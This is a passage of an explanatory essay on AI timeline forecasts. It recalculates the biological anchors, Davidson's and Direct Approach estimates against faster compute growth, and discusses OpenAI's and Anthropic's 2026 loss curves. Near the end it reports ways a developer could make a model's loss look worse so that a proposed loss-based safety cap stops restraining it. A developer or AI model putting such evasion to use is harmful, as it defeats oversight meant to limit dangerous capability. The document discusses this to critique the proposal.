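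Saturation is also more serious for direct measures. A developer can measure a better model's loss on the same text as before, but METR needs new tasks and new data on how long they take people, which can change the trend. METR's larger suite shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days, which by itself makes the forecast date for the one-year threshold nearly five months earlier.

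## 2025 and 2026: the old forecasts recalculated

METR's forecast dates moved because its doubling time got shorter, while its threshold stayed the same. The forecasts of 2020 and 2023 need a much larger correction of the same kind. By 2025 there was enough data to show that effective compute had grown far more than those forecasts assumed.

### How fast effective compute grew

Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's date was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's estimate is 200%, a threefold gain. Their estimates of spending and the price of compute were closer, though neither allowed for longer training runs. Physical compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, and including the threefold gain from algorithms, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year.

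Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less compute than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task, and according to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent rate of progress differs about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones.

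GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. The median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, so training compute had to grow by eleven orders of magnitude to reach it.

| Assumed growth | Yearly factor | Requirement met in |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 | 2.5 | 2048 |
| The same, with algorithms halving the requirement every 16 months | 3.1 | 2042 |
| The rate that the retrospective gives for Cotra and Davidson | 3.6 | 2040 |
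| Cotra's rates, with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms | 5.6 | 2035 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 10.7 | 2031 |

Even if Cotra had used the 16-month figure unchanged, her date would have been about a decade later than the one in the last row. As Astral Codex Ten says, correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone closes most of the gap.

The 3.6 in the third row is doubtful. It may be a mistake, because the retrospective gives the same number for Epoch's estimate of physical compute, and Davidson's original settings imply growth of about 2.5-fold. That rate gives a date much closer to the median of 2052 from Cotra's model. The agreement is partly luck, because her model assumes a different rate of budget growth before 2025 and later limits every source of growth.

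### What moved Davidson's model to 2030

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's model against Epoch's data. Astral Codex Ten reports that with Epoch's numbers the model puts AGI in 2030, and takes this as evidence that growth rates caused the error. But Crox also changed the bridge assumption.

Crox first raised the growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. That moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then lowered the training requirement, which Davidson had set at 10³⁶ FLOP. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, had taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute to train and could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. In Davidson's model, going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, Crox arrived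 at a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for growth to slow as budgets and energy become harder to find, and gave a rounded overall result of 2030. The lower requirement moves the date more than the faster growth does, whichever change is applied first. The retrospective's lesson was that one badly estimated input can ruin a forecast. This fits Cotra's median, which moves to about 2031 with the growth correction alone, but it does not explain the 2030 date from Davidson's model.

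Crox's approach has an advantage over basing the requirement on the brain, because it starts from what existing systems can do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out that Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, determined the requirement for AGI by the same method as biological anchors. An error in that method would affect all three.

Crox's version still relies on two judgements. Crox based the 2.5% loosely on METR's tests of research engineering and on interviews with AI researchers, but nobody had measured it. The six orders of magnitude are also a guess.

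Crox varied both judgements. AI can do every research task by the end of 2026 if systems could do 10% of them in 2024, the whole gap is 4.5 orders of magnitude, and growth does not slow. The date moves to the mid-2030s if systems could do only 1% in 2024, the gap is eight orders of magnitude, and growth slows sharply. The first scenario now looks wrong, since METR found in November 2026 that models were still weak on tasks that require judgement.

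### The price of a bridge assumption in years

An error in a bridge assumption changes the compute requirement by some number of orders of magnitude. To convert it into time, we divide by the number of orders that supply gains each year:

delay in years = change in orders of magnitude / log₁₀(yearly growth)

At 2.5-fold annual growth, each order of magnitude takes about 2.6 years. It takes 1.8 years at 3.6-fold growth and just under a year at 10.7-fold growth.

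In biological anchors, a tenfold longer horizon adds one order of magnitude to the required training compute. In the Direct Approach, a tenfold increase in the required length adds about 6.5 orders (1/0.154) with the original Chinchilla constants and about 5.6 with the refitted ones. A tenfold smaller slowdown factor has the same effect.

| Change in the assumption | Orders of magnitude | Years at 2.5-fold growth | At 3.6-fold | At 10.7-fold |
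|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological anchors** | | | | |
| Horizon ten times longer | 1 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Horizon from 29 seconds to 130 days | 5.6 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Horizon from one second to 32 years | 9 | 23 | 16 | 9 |
| **Direct Approach, original constants** | | | | |
| Length ten times longer, or slowdown ten times smaller | 6.5 | 17 | 12 | 6 |
| Slowdown from 289 to 9.85 | 9.6 | 24 | 17 | 9 |
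| Length from 3,129 to 141,714 tokens | 10.8 | 28 | 19 | 10 |
| **Direct Approach, refitted constants** | | | | |
| Length ten times longer, or slowdown ten times smaller | 5.6 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Slowdown from 289 to 9.85 | 8.2 | 21 | 15 | 8 |
| Length from 3,129 to 141,714 tokens | 9.3 | 24 | 17 | 9 |

The ranges for the Direct Approach cover the middle 70% of what Epoch's staff thought plausible. The matching range for the horizon in biological anchors is 29 seconds to 130 days, the middle 70% of Cotra's weight on the three neural network anchors. On this comparison, each of the two inputs that Epoch's staff guessed adds more uncertainty to the requirement than Cotra's horizon does. The two inputs' combined range of about 14 orders of magnitude equals 14 years of growth at the fastest of the three growth rates and 36 years at the slowest.

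The Direct Approach is also more sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. Doubling the horizon delays Cotra's date by about nine months at 2.5-fold growth, while doubling the required length delays the Direct Approach's date by five years. Requiring a model to pass for human over two papers instead of one therefore changes the forecast more than doubling the horizon three times.

Raising growth from 2.5-fold to 10.7-fold divides every delay in the table by about 2.6. Developers therefore pass through the uncertain range sooner, though the requirement is no better known than before.

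### Did the choice of horizon matter?

Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why Cotra's choice between horizons mattered little. One is that her highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. This is correct, since the median of her combined distribution is between 10³⁴ and 10³⁵ FLOP, within about half an order of magnitude of that anchor's median. A difference of half an order of magnitude shifts the forecast by little more than a year, even at 2.5-fold annual growth.

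Cotra's medians for short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of the roughly twelve that the forecast has to cross. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would take 18 years to cover that difference, and 10.7-fold growth would take just under seven. This counts against the other reason, which is that the differences between horizons are small compared with the total distance.

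The growth correction in the first table moved the date 17 years earlier, from 2048 to 2031. At the growth rate Cotra assumed, the choice between short and long horizons therefore mattered about as much as the mistake about growth. The horizon looks unimportant now only because growth turned out to be fast.

The horizon error also stays constant over time, while the growth-rate error accumulates. A horizon that is a thousand times too long overstates the requirement by three orders of magnitude in every year of the forecast. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and the model uses 2.5-fold, the model falls behind by another 0.64 orders of magnitude each year. After six years it is 3.8 orders behind, slightly more than the difference between the short and medium anchors. After 11 years the error equals the difference between the short and long anchors.

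Averaging also helps only readers who are unsure which anchor to use, and many of Cotra's critics were fairly sure. A reader who accepted only the long-horizon or only the short-horizon anchor had no other anchor to offset it. The average is a poor guide to the chance of an early arrival, which depends on how much weight the low compute requirements get.

She used a wide distribution for the horizon but not for growth. The retrospective quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who objected that the model is overconfident because it treats the halving times for compute prices and algorithms as fixed values. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now consider most likely. A range of growth rates would have given early dates more probability under every anchor.

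### When growth slows

The table of delays assumes that growth continues at one rate until developers meet the requirement. If growth slows before then, a higher requirement adds more years than the table shows, because the additional growth has to happen at the slower rate.

Epoch's interactive version of the Direct Approach shows how large this effect can be. If supply grew 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold increase in the required length should delay the date by about six years, but Convergence Analysis found a delay of 24 years in its test. Epoch's adjustment for the upper bound reduces the change in the requirement to about 4.7 orders of magnitude. Over 24 years, that is average supply growth of only about 1.6-fold a year.

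Supply slows this much because Epoch AI assumed limits on supply growth. A single training run can use at most about 0.14% of world output (the central value), or $165 billion in 2023. Algorithmic efficiency also approaches a ceiling, typically about five orders of magnitude above its starting level.

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* also varied the slowdown factor:

| Slowdown factor, 10th to 90th percentile | Central value | Median date |
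|---|---|---|
| 6.6 to 433 | 53 | 2033 |
| 5 to 100 | 22 | 2039 |
| 2 to 5 | 3 | 2076 |

According to the formula, after the model's adjustment for the upper bound, the first step down in this table adds about 1.8 orders of magnitude to the requirement and the second adds about four. The first step delays the forecast by 3.4 years per order of magnitude, and the second by more than nine. These figures are rough because the tests narrowed the range as well as lowering its centre, but they show how quickly the delay from a higher requirement increases once budgets stop growing.

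Changes in the other direction had little effect. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could get was 2025, because the model already discounts requirements that past training runs met. Setting the requirement too high can therefore move this model's date by decades, but setting it too low moves the date by only a few years.

The refitted Chinchilla constants also matter more here. Convergence Analysis tried them in Epoch's original code, which uses somewhat different inputs from the interactive model. The median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the chance of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the same drop in the requirement would bring the median date forward by only about two years.

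Growth could slow fairly soon. Crox expected physical compute to keep growing at the same pace only until about 2030, after which each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models. Crox estimated that energy would become a serious constraint at about 10²⁹ FLOP, 100 times the compute of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that increase takes about three and a half years.

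AI could also speed up growth by doing the research itself. In Crox's central run of Davidson's model, the effective compute of the largest models rises by about ten orders of magnitude in 2028 and 2029. At that rate, developers would cross Cotra's whole range of horizons in under two years. But the acceleration starts only when AI can do most of the research, and the bridge assumption determines how much compute that takes. If it takes little, developers reach the acceleration before budgets run out, but if it takes a lot, they may have to make the remaining progress after growth has slowed, with much less help from AI.

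### The requirements and the models of 2026

A round figure for a very large training run in 2026 is 10²⁷ FLOP, equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms or 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2023 algorithms. The table compares this run with the median requirements. The last three columns give the year in which supply would reach each requirement, counting from the end of 2026. In the middle of these three columns, growth drops from 10.7-fold to 2.5-fold a year at the end of 2030.

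| Requirement | Median FLOP | Orders of magnitude left | 10.7-fold growth | Slower after 2030 | 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ | None | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 1.1 | 2028 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10³³ | 3.6 | 2030 | 2030 | 2036 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 4.6 | 2031 | 2032 | 2038 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 8.1 | 2034 | 2041 | 2047 |
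| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 11.1 | 2037 | 2048 | 2055 |
| Direct Approach, after Epoch's adjustment | 10³² | 3.7 | 2030 | 2030 | 2036 |
| Direct Approach, before it | 10³⁵ | 6.6 | 2033 | 2037 | 2043 |

These are dates at which a developer could meet a median requirement, not forecasts of transformative AI. They are most useful for comparing the columns. If growth stays fast throughout, the short-horizon and long-horizon dates are less than seven years apart. If growth slows after 2030, they are 13 years apart, because developers meet the short-horizon requirement before the slowdown but cover half of the distance from there to the long-horizon requirement after growth has slowed.

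**The lifetime anchor.** Developers have passed this anchor's median by a factor of about 70. By Crox's estimate of o1's effective compute, they reached the median around the end of 2024. Systems have since solved open problems in mathematics and can finish software tasks that take people many hours, but they have not met Cotra's test of making the world economy grow ten times as fast as before. This counts against the anchor, though some of its distribution lies well above the median, and the economic effects of a capable system could take years to appear. Cotra gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast, so dropping it would hardly change the result.

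**Short horizons.** This anchor's median is about 14 times the compute of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. The tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimated for early reasoning models would close nearly all of that gap. Astral Codex Ten considers reasoning models too small a change to show on a scale of orders of magnitude. That is fair for the medium anchor, where the gain is one order of magnitude out of eleven, but for the short anchor it determines whether developers have already roughly met the requirement.

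The test will be imperfect, because Cotra's short-horizon model has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and effective compute treats a much smaller model with better training as equivalent to it. If such a model falls short, a defender of the anchor can still argue that nobody has trained a brain-sized model.

**The Direct Approach.** With a slowdown of 50 and the original constants, the formula gives about 1,900 tokens as the length over which text from a 2026 run of this size should pass for human. That is a third of an average scientific paper. Systems of 2026 have nevertheless produced proofs that experts had sought for decades, helped by reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the formula leaves out. These results are compatible with the Direct Approach as an upper bound, but in mathematics, at least, AI systems could do research well before they could produce indistinguishable text of the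 length that Epoch's staff had thought necessary.

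## November and December 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss curves

Until late 2026, the leading companies kept the losses of their best models secret, so forecasters who used loss had to rely on scaling laws from older or smaller models. On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published Anthropic's in reply. Outsiders could now compare frontier models' losses with their capabilities.

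### What OpenAI measured

Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wants companies to track progress in that process directly. He does this by measuring each base model's log-perplexity, or loss per token, on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company held out of training.

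The figures below come from two summaries of the published data, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the loss. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens.

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability |
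|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

These small differences compound over a long passage. GPT-6.2 Astra typically gives a 100-token piece of this code about nine billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it.

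According to 机器之心, Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because loss sums up broad ability in one number, saturates less easily, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. He also thinks it might give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet.

### From 0.76 to 0.70

Pachocki also wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. His prediction of further transformative capabilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70 is a bridge assumption.

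There is some evidence that lower loss brings greater capability. OpenAI's models have become more capable as their loss has fallen, and the latest large drop coincided with new mathematical results. OpenAI also found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, which suggests that better prediction itself adds some ability. A forecaster could reasonably expect another drop of similar size to bring something valuable.

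But none of this is a reason to choose 0.70 in particular. The range happens to include a perplexity of two, which means that the model's uncertainty is on average equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. Nothing in the theory of loss connects that value with an ability. The figure of 0.76 also came from looking at a model that could already do the mathematics. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale.

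That is partly because nobody outside OpenAI had the scale. Forecasters had predicted some things from loss on other scales. In 2020, for example, Finnveden projected average benchmark scores, but those were scores on existing tests. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found in 2024 became visible only after models had crossed them, and research mathematics seems to have followed the same pattern.

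Even the link between a loss of 0.76 and mathematical ability depends partly on training after pretraining. The loss is that of a base model, while the mathematical ability is that of a finished system that had also gone through reinforcement learning and could reason at length. A base model with the same loss in 2023 would have had neither advantage.

Results from other companies do not help locate the threshold either. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, two days before Pachocki's post. But Anthropic measures loss on its own code, where its models score between 0.2 and 0.35, and nobody can convert these figures to OpenAI's scale.

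Pachocki's expectation is also too vague to test. "Transformative capabilities" might mean AI that transforms the world economy or just another set of surprising results. A testable version would specify a set of tasks, a limit on the compute used for answering, and the share of tasks that a finished model should complete once its base model reaches 0.70.

### Loss began to fall seven times faster

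In their analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend suggest the rate increased by a factor of four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

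A scaling law predicts the opposite when compute grows steadily. As loss nears its floor, each further drop takes a larger multiple of compute, so the curve should flatten.

Pachocki's forecast depends heavily on which trend is used. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four, both in early 2027. At the earlier rate, it would reach 0.70 in spring 2028 and 0.68 in spring 2029.

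The forecast also depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which is unknown. The table shows what it would take to lower the loss from 0.732 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, if reducible loss falls with effective compute as in the published Chinchilla law and effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

| Assumed floor | Increase in effective compute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.9-fold | 3 months |
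| 0.50 | 3.7-fold | 7 months |
| 0.60 | 12-fold | 13 months |
| 0.65 | 106-fold | 2 years |
| 0.69 or higher | – | Never |

These floors are illustrative, and the exponent comes from different text. But the calculation has the same weakness as the Direct Approach, because a small error in the floor greatly changes the result when the target is close to that floor.

### Why the curve might have bent

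*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the simplest explanation is a backlog of improvements. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the whole backlog, and used its unused computing capacity for several larger runs in quick succession. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time for this. gw criticised METR for leaving this explanation out.

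OpenAI's numbers support it. As Mowshowitz points out, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model, and OpenAI then went back to smaller ones. The record low fell from 0.99 in late 2022 to 0.876 in February 2025, or about 0.05 a year, and then to 0.761 in November 2026, or about 0.07 a year. Measured this way, the acceleration is about 1.3-fold instead of sevenfold, because the record lows exclude the smaller models that made the earlier trend look flat.

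The recent fall is still real, since nearly all of the drop below GPT-4.5's level happened within 2026. But its cause affects how far a forecaster should extend the steep line. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall should slow down once the backlog is gone. If AI is speeding up pretraining research, the fall could continue or get steeper. Less than a year of data is not enough to tell which is happening.

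Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, partly because recent developers have put more emphasis on code. More code in the training text lowers the loss on held-out code, even if the model gets no better at anything else. Raschka also mentions the share of code in the training mix as a possible source of gains. The effect is limited, however. If only code helped a model predict code, the Chinchilla exponents imply that doubling the amount of code would cut the part of the loss that comes from limited data by about a fifth.

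A change of tokenizer could have distorted the early part of the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o used about 200,000. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 on GPT-4's scale. Progress from 2023 to 2025 would then be greater than the chart shows, and the bend in 2026 would be less sharp. The tokenizer change could not explain the steep fall afterwards, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

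OpenAI also admits that its held-out set is small. Random error is unlikely to matter much. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats, a test of 100,000 independent tokens has a standard error of only about 0.006 nats, and scoring every model on the same text makes comparisons more precise. The bigger worry is that a small set might cover only a few kinds of code, and that newer models might have improved unusually fast on those kinds.

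Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an internal model in November. The rate of decline roughly doubled, from about 0.020 a year to 0.043. METR updated its post to note that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Because the decline sped up at both companies, a fault in OpenAI's test is less likely to be the whole explanation for its results, but only OpenAI's decline seems to have sped up sevenfold.

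### The same loss with very different scores

Kaplan calls Pachocki's disclosure a valuable contribution but doubts that loss alone is a good enough measure of ability. His main evidence is a set of models that have nearly the same loss but very different scores on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, on OpenAI's code** | | |
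| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic, on Anthropic's code** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

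Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by only 0.002 while the score rose by 22 points. That rise equals about 16 months of progress at the rate of 16.6 points a year that Ivanov takes from Epoch AI's trend for the best models. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning account for most of this gain. The three Claude Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight months with no measurable change in loss.

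A model with lower loss can also be less capable. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI gave o3 large-scale reasoning training that GPT-4.5 never had, so comparing the two is not a fair test of what pretraining contributes. With the same later training, GPT-4.5's base model might well have scored higher than o3. Kaplan's objection applies when someone infers a finished system's ability directly from its loss.

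(Comparisons between the two companies are less exact, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.)

The objection matters for Pachocki's proposal that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to train a model below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit restrains dangerous ability only under the bridge assumption that a given loss keeps corresponding to about the same ability. In 2025, a limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

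A limit on loss could also weaken the relationship between loss and capability. Kaplan lists several ways a developer could make its loss look worse without harming the finished model. It could change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of the training steps) at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or measure loss on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by reporting a poor figure. Making a model look weak on a capability index is harder, since the developer must either sell a worse product or lie. A developer could also move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, which the loss measurement wouldn't cover.

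Loss and ability can diverge even without any such motive. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that the more accurate of two models does not always have the better perplexity, because a more confident model must also be sufficiently more accurate to score better. For example, suppose one model's top choice is right for 95% of tokens. The model gives the right token a probability of 99% in those cases and 0.1% in the rest, so its loss is 0.355. A second model's top choice is right for only 90% of tokens, and it gives the right token a probability of 90% in those cases and 10% in the rest. Its loss is lower, at 0.325, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

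### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic also disclosed roughly how much compute it used for training, which is the input to the first half of the conversion, from compute to loss. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some of them were the most capable models available. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much.

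Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have become the main source of new ability, which makes total training compute a much poorer guide to ability than loss is. He thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without slowing its research or ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Compute would perhaps still be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

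This is a problem for any forecast that infers a model's effective compute from the size of its training run. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2026, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is less than a hundredth of the median for Cotra's short-horizon anchor, and a tenth of the effective compute of the round 10²⁷ FLOP run used for the dates in the previous section. Either algorithms have improved by much more than threefold a year and the forecaster has underestimated the supply of effective compute, or today's abilities require less of it than the bridge assumption implies.

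Published loss curves could help separate these cases if they included compute. Raschka said he would love to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Unlike a chart against time, it would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

### How fast ability rises at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples are individual models and include the first jump to reasoning. Ivanov estimated how quickly ability at a given loss has risen since that jump. He collected every reasoning model with downloadable weights, an ECI score and a known base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his computer. The 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

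He measured each base model's loss himself, on text that was newer than any of the models' training data, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

If two models have base models that predict text equally well, the coefficient c is the expected difference in their scores for each year between their releases. Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best score of any open-weight reasoning model rose by 13.3 points a year. Scores at a fixed loss therefore rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

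The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov measured loss on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), and the choice of mixture made little difference. This eases Ord's concern about using code as a test, though it cannot rule out an unusual change in OpenAI's own training data.

The result means that a loss threshold goes out of date. Suppose someone expects an important ability at an ECI score 20 points above the best open-weight model. At 13.3 points a year, reaching that score takes 18 months. A forecaster who assumes the relationship between loss and ability won't change counts only the roughly 6.4 points a year that come with lower loss, and so expects to wait more than three years.

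Ivanov draws a similar conclusion about Pachocki's proposal. If the result applies to closed models, holding loss constant could at most halve the speed of progress. He is unsure that it does, especially if a limit left later training as the only way for developers to improve their models. They would then put more money and effort into it, and c might rise.

All 19 models in the sample are reasoning models, so the regression also leaves out the largest change, the jump from GPT-4o to o3, which added about 24 points a year at almost the same loss. Another such jump would make 6.9 points a year far too low. The figure could also be too high for a leading company, because developers of open-weight models can train on the output of stronger closed models, which might speed up their progress at a fixed loss.

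The release date is a stand-in for everything that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning, longer answers, and any tendency to train on material that resembles the benchmarks. Because later models usually have lower losses too, the effects of release date and loss are difficult to separate with so few models. The estimate changed more when Ivanov used only models from a single company, although 52% always stayed within the margin of error.

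### A bend in loss but not in the capability indices

If lower loss brings more ability, the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss should have made capability scores rise faster in 2026. On 5 December, three METR researchers pointed out that this had not happened. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, the MCI, shows a change of trend at that point.

OpenAI's scores on the AECI illustrate the puzzle. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points, or about 24 a year. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by 27 points, or about 17 a year. A drop in loss 70 times as large came with slower progress. (An average over 19 months could hide some acceleration near the end.)

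The METR researchers tentatively suggest that benchmark scores depend on both how well a model predicts text and how well it uses additional output tokens. Models can write as much as they need on both indices, so a model that can plan, check its work and start again will score higher even if its base model predicts text no better than before.

These two kinds of progress can produce the same benchmark score. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time, so it finishes the task 12% of the time. Better pretraining, which lowers the loss, might raise its accuracy to 95% a step and its success rate to 36%. The model could reach the same accuracy and success rate without a lower loss if it learned to notice and fix half of its errors.

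OpenAI's progress may have shifted from one source to the other. The following division is invented, but it would produce the pattern that METR describes:

| Gain in index points | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From better prediction | 2 | 9 |
| From better use of output tokens | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

The index rises in a straight line even though both of its sources change sharply. A forecaster who extends that line assumes that these changes will keep offsetting each other. If gains from pretraining continue and models start to improve faster at using tokens again, the line will bend upwards. If OpenAI has exhausted a backlog of pretraining improvements and models keep improving slowly at using tokens, the line will flatten.

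The history of the indices fits this account. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time.

The best ECI score can come from any developer, whereas the loss curve with the sharp bend is OpenAI's alone, which makes the two harder to compare. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's comment thread begun in 2024, observes that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their growth also roughly doubled. METR is not certain of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

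nostalgebraist suspects that the gains from reasoning simply reached Anthropic later. If so, each company had one acceleration, and a chart of the best score from any company mixes their timing together. That might hide a change at a single company, but it does not solve METR's puzzle, since OpenAI's own scores did not speed up between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra either.

Evaluators could test METR's explanation by giving OpenAI's models the same tasks but requiring an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. If better prediction drove the gains of 2026 while models improved more slowly at using tokens, scores on this test should have been nearly flat from 2023 to 2025 and then risen sharply. OpenAI's finding that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without a chain of thought gives the explanation some support, but a proper test would need scores for each model in the series, to see whether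 their trend changes at the same point as the loss.
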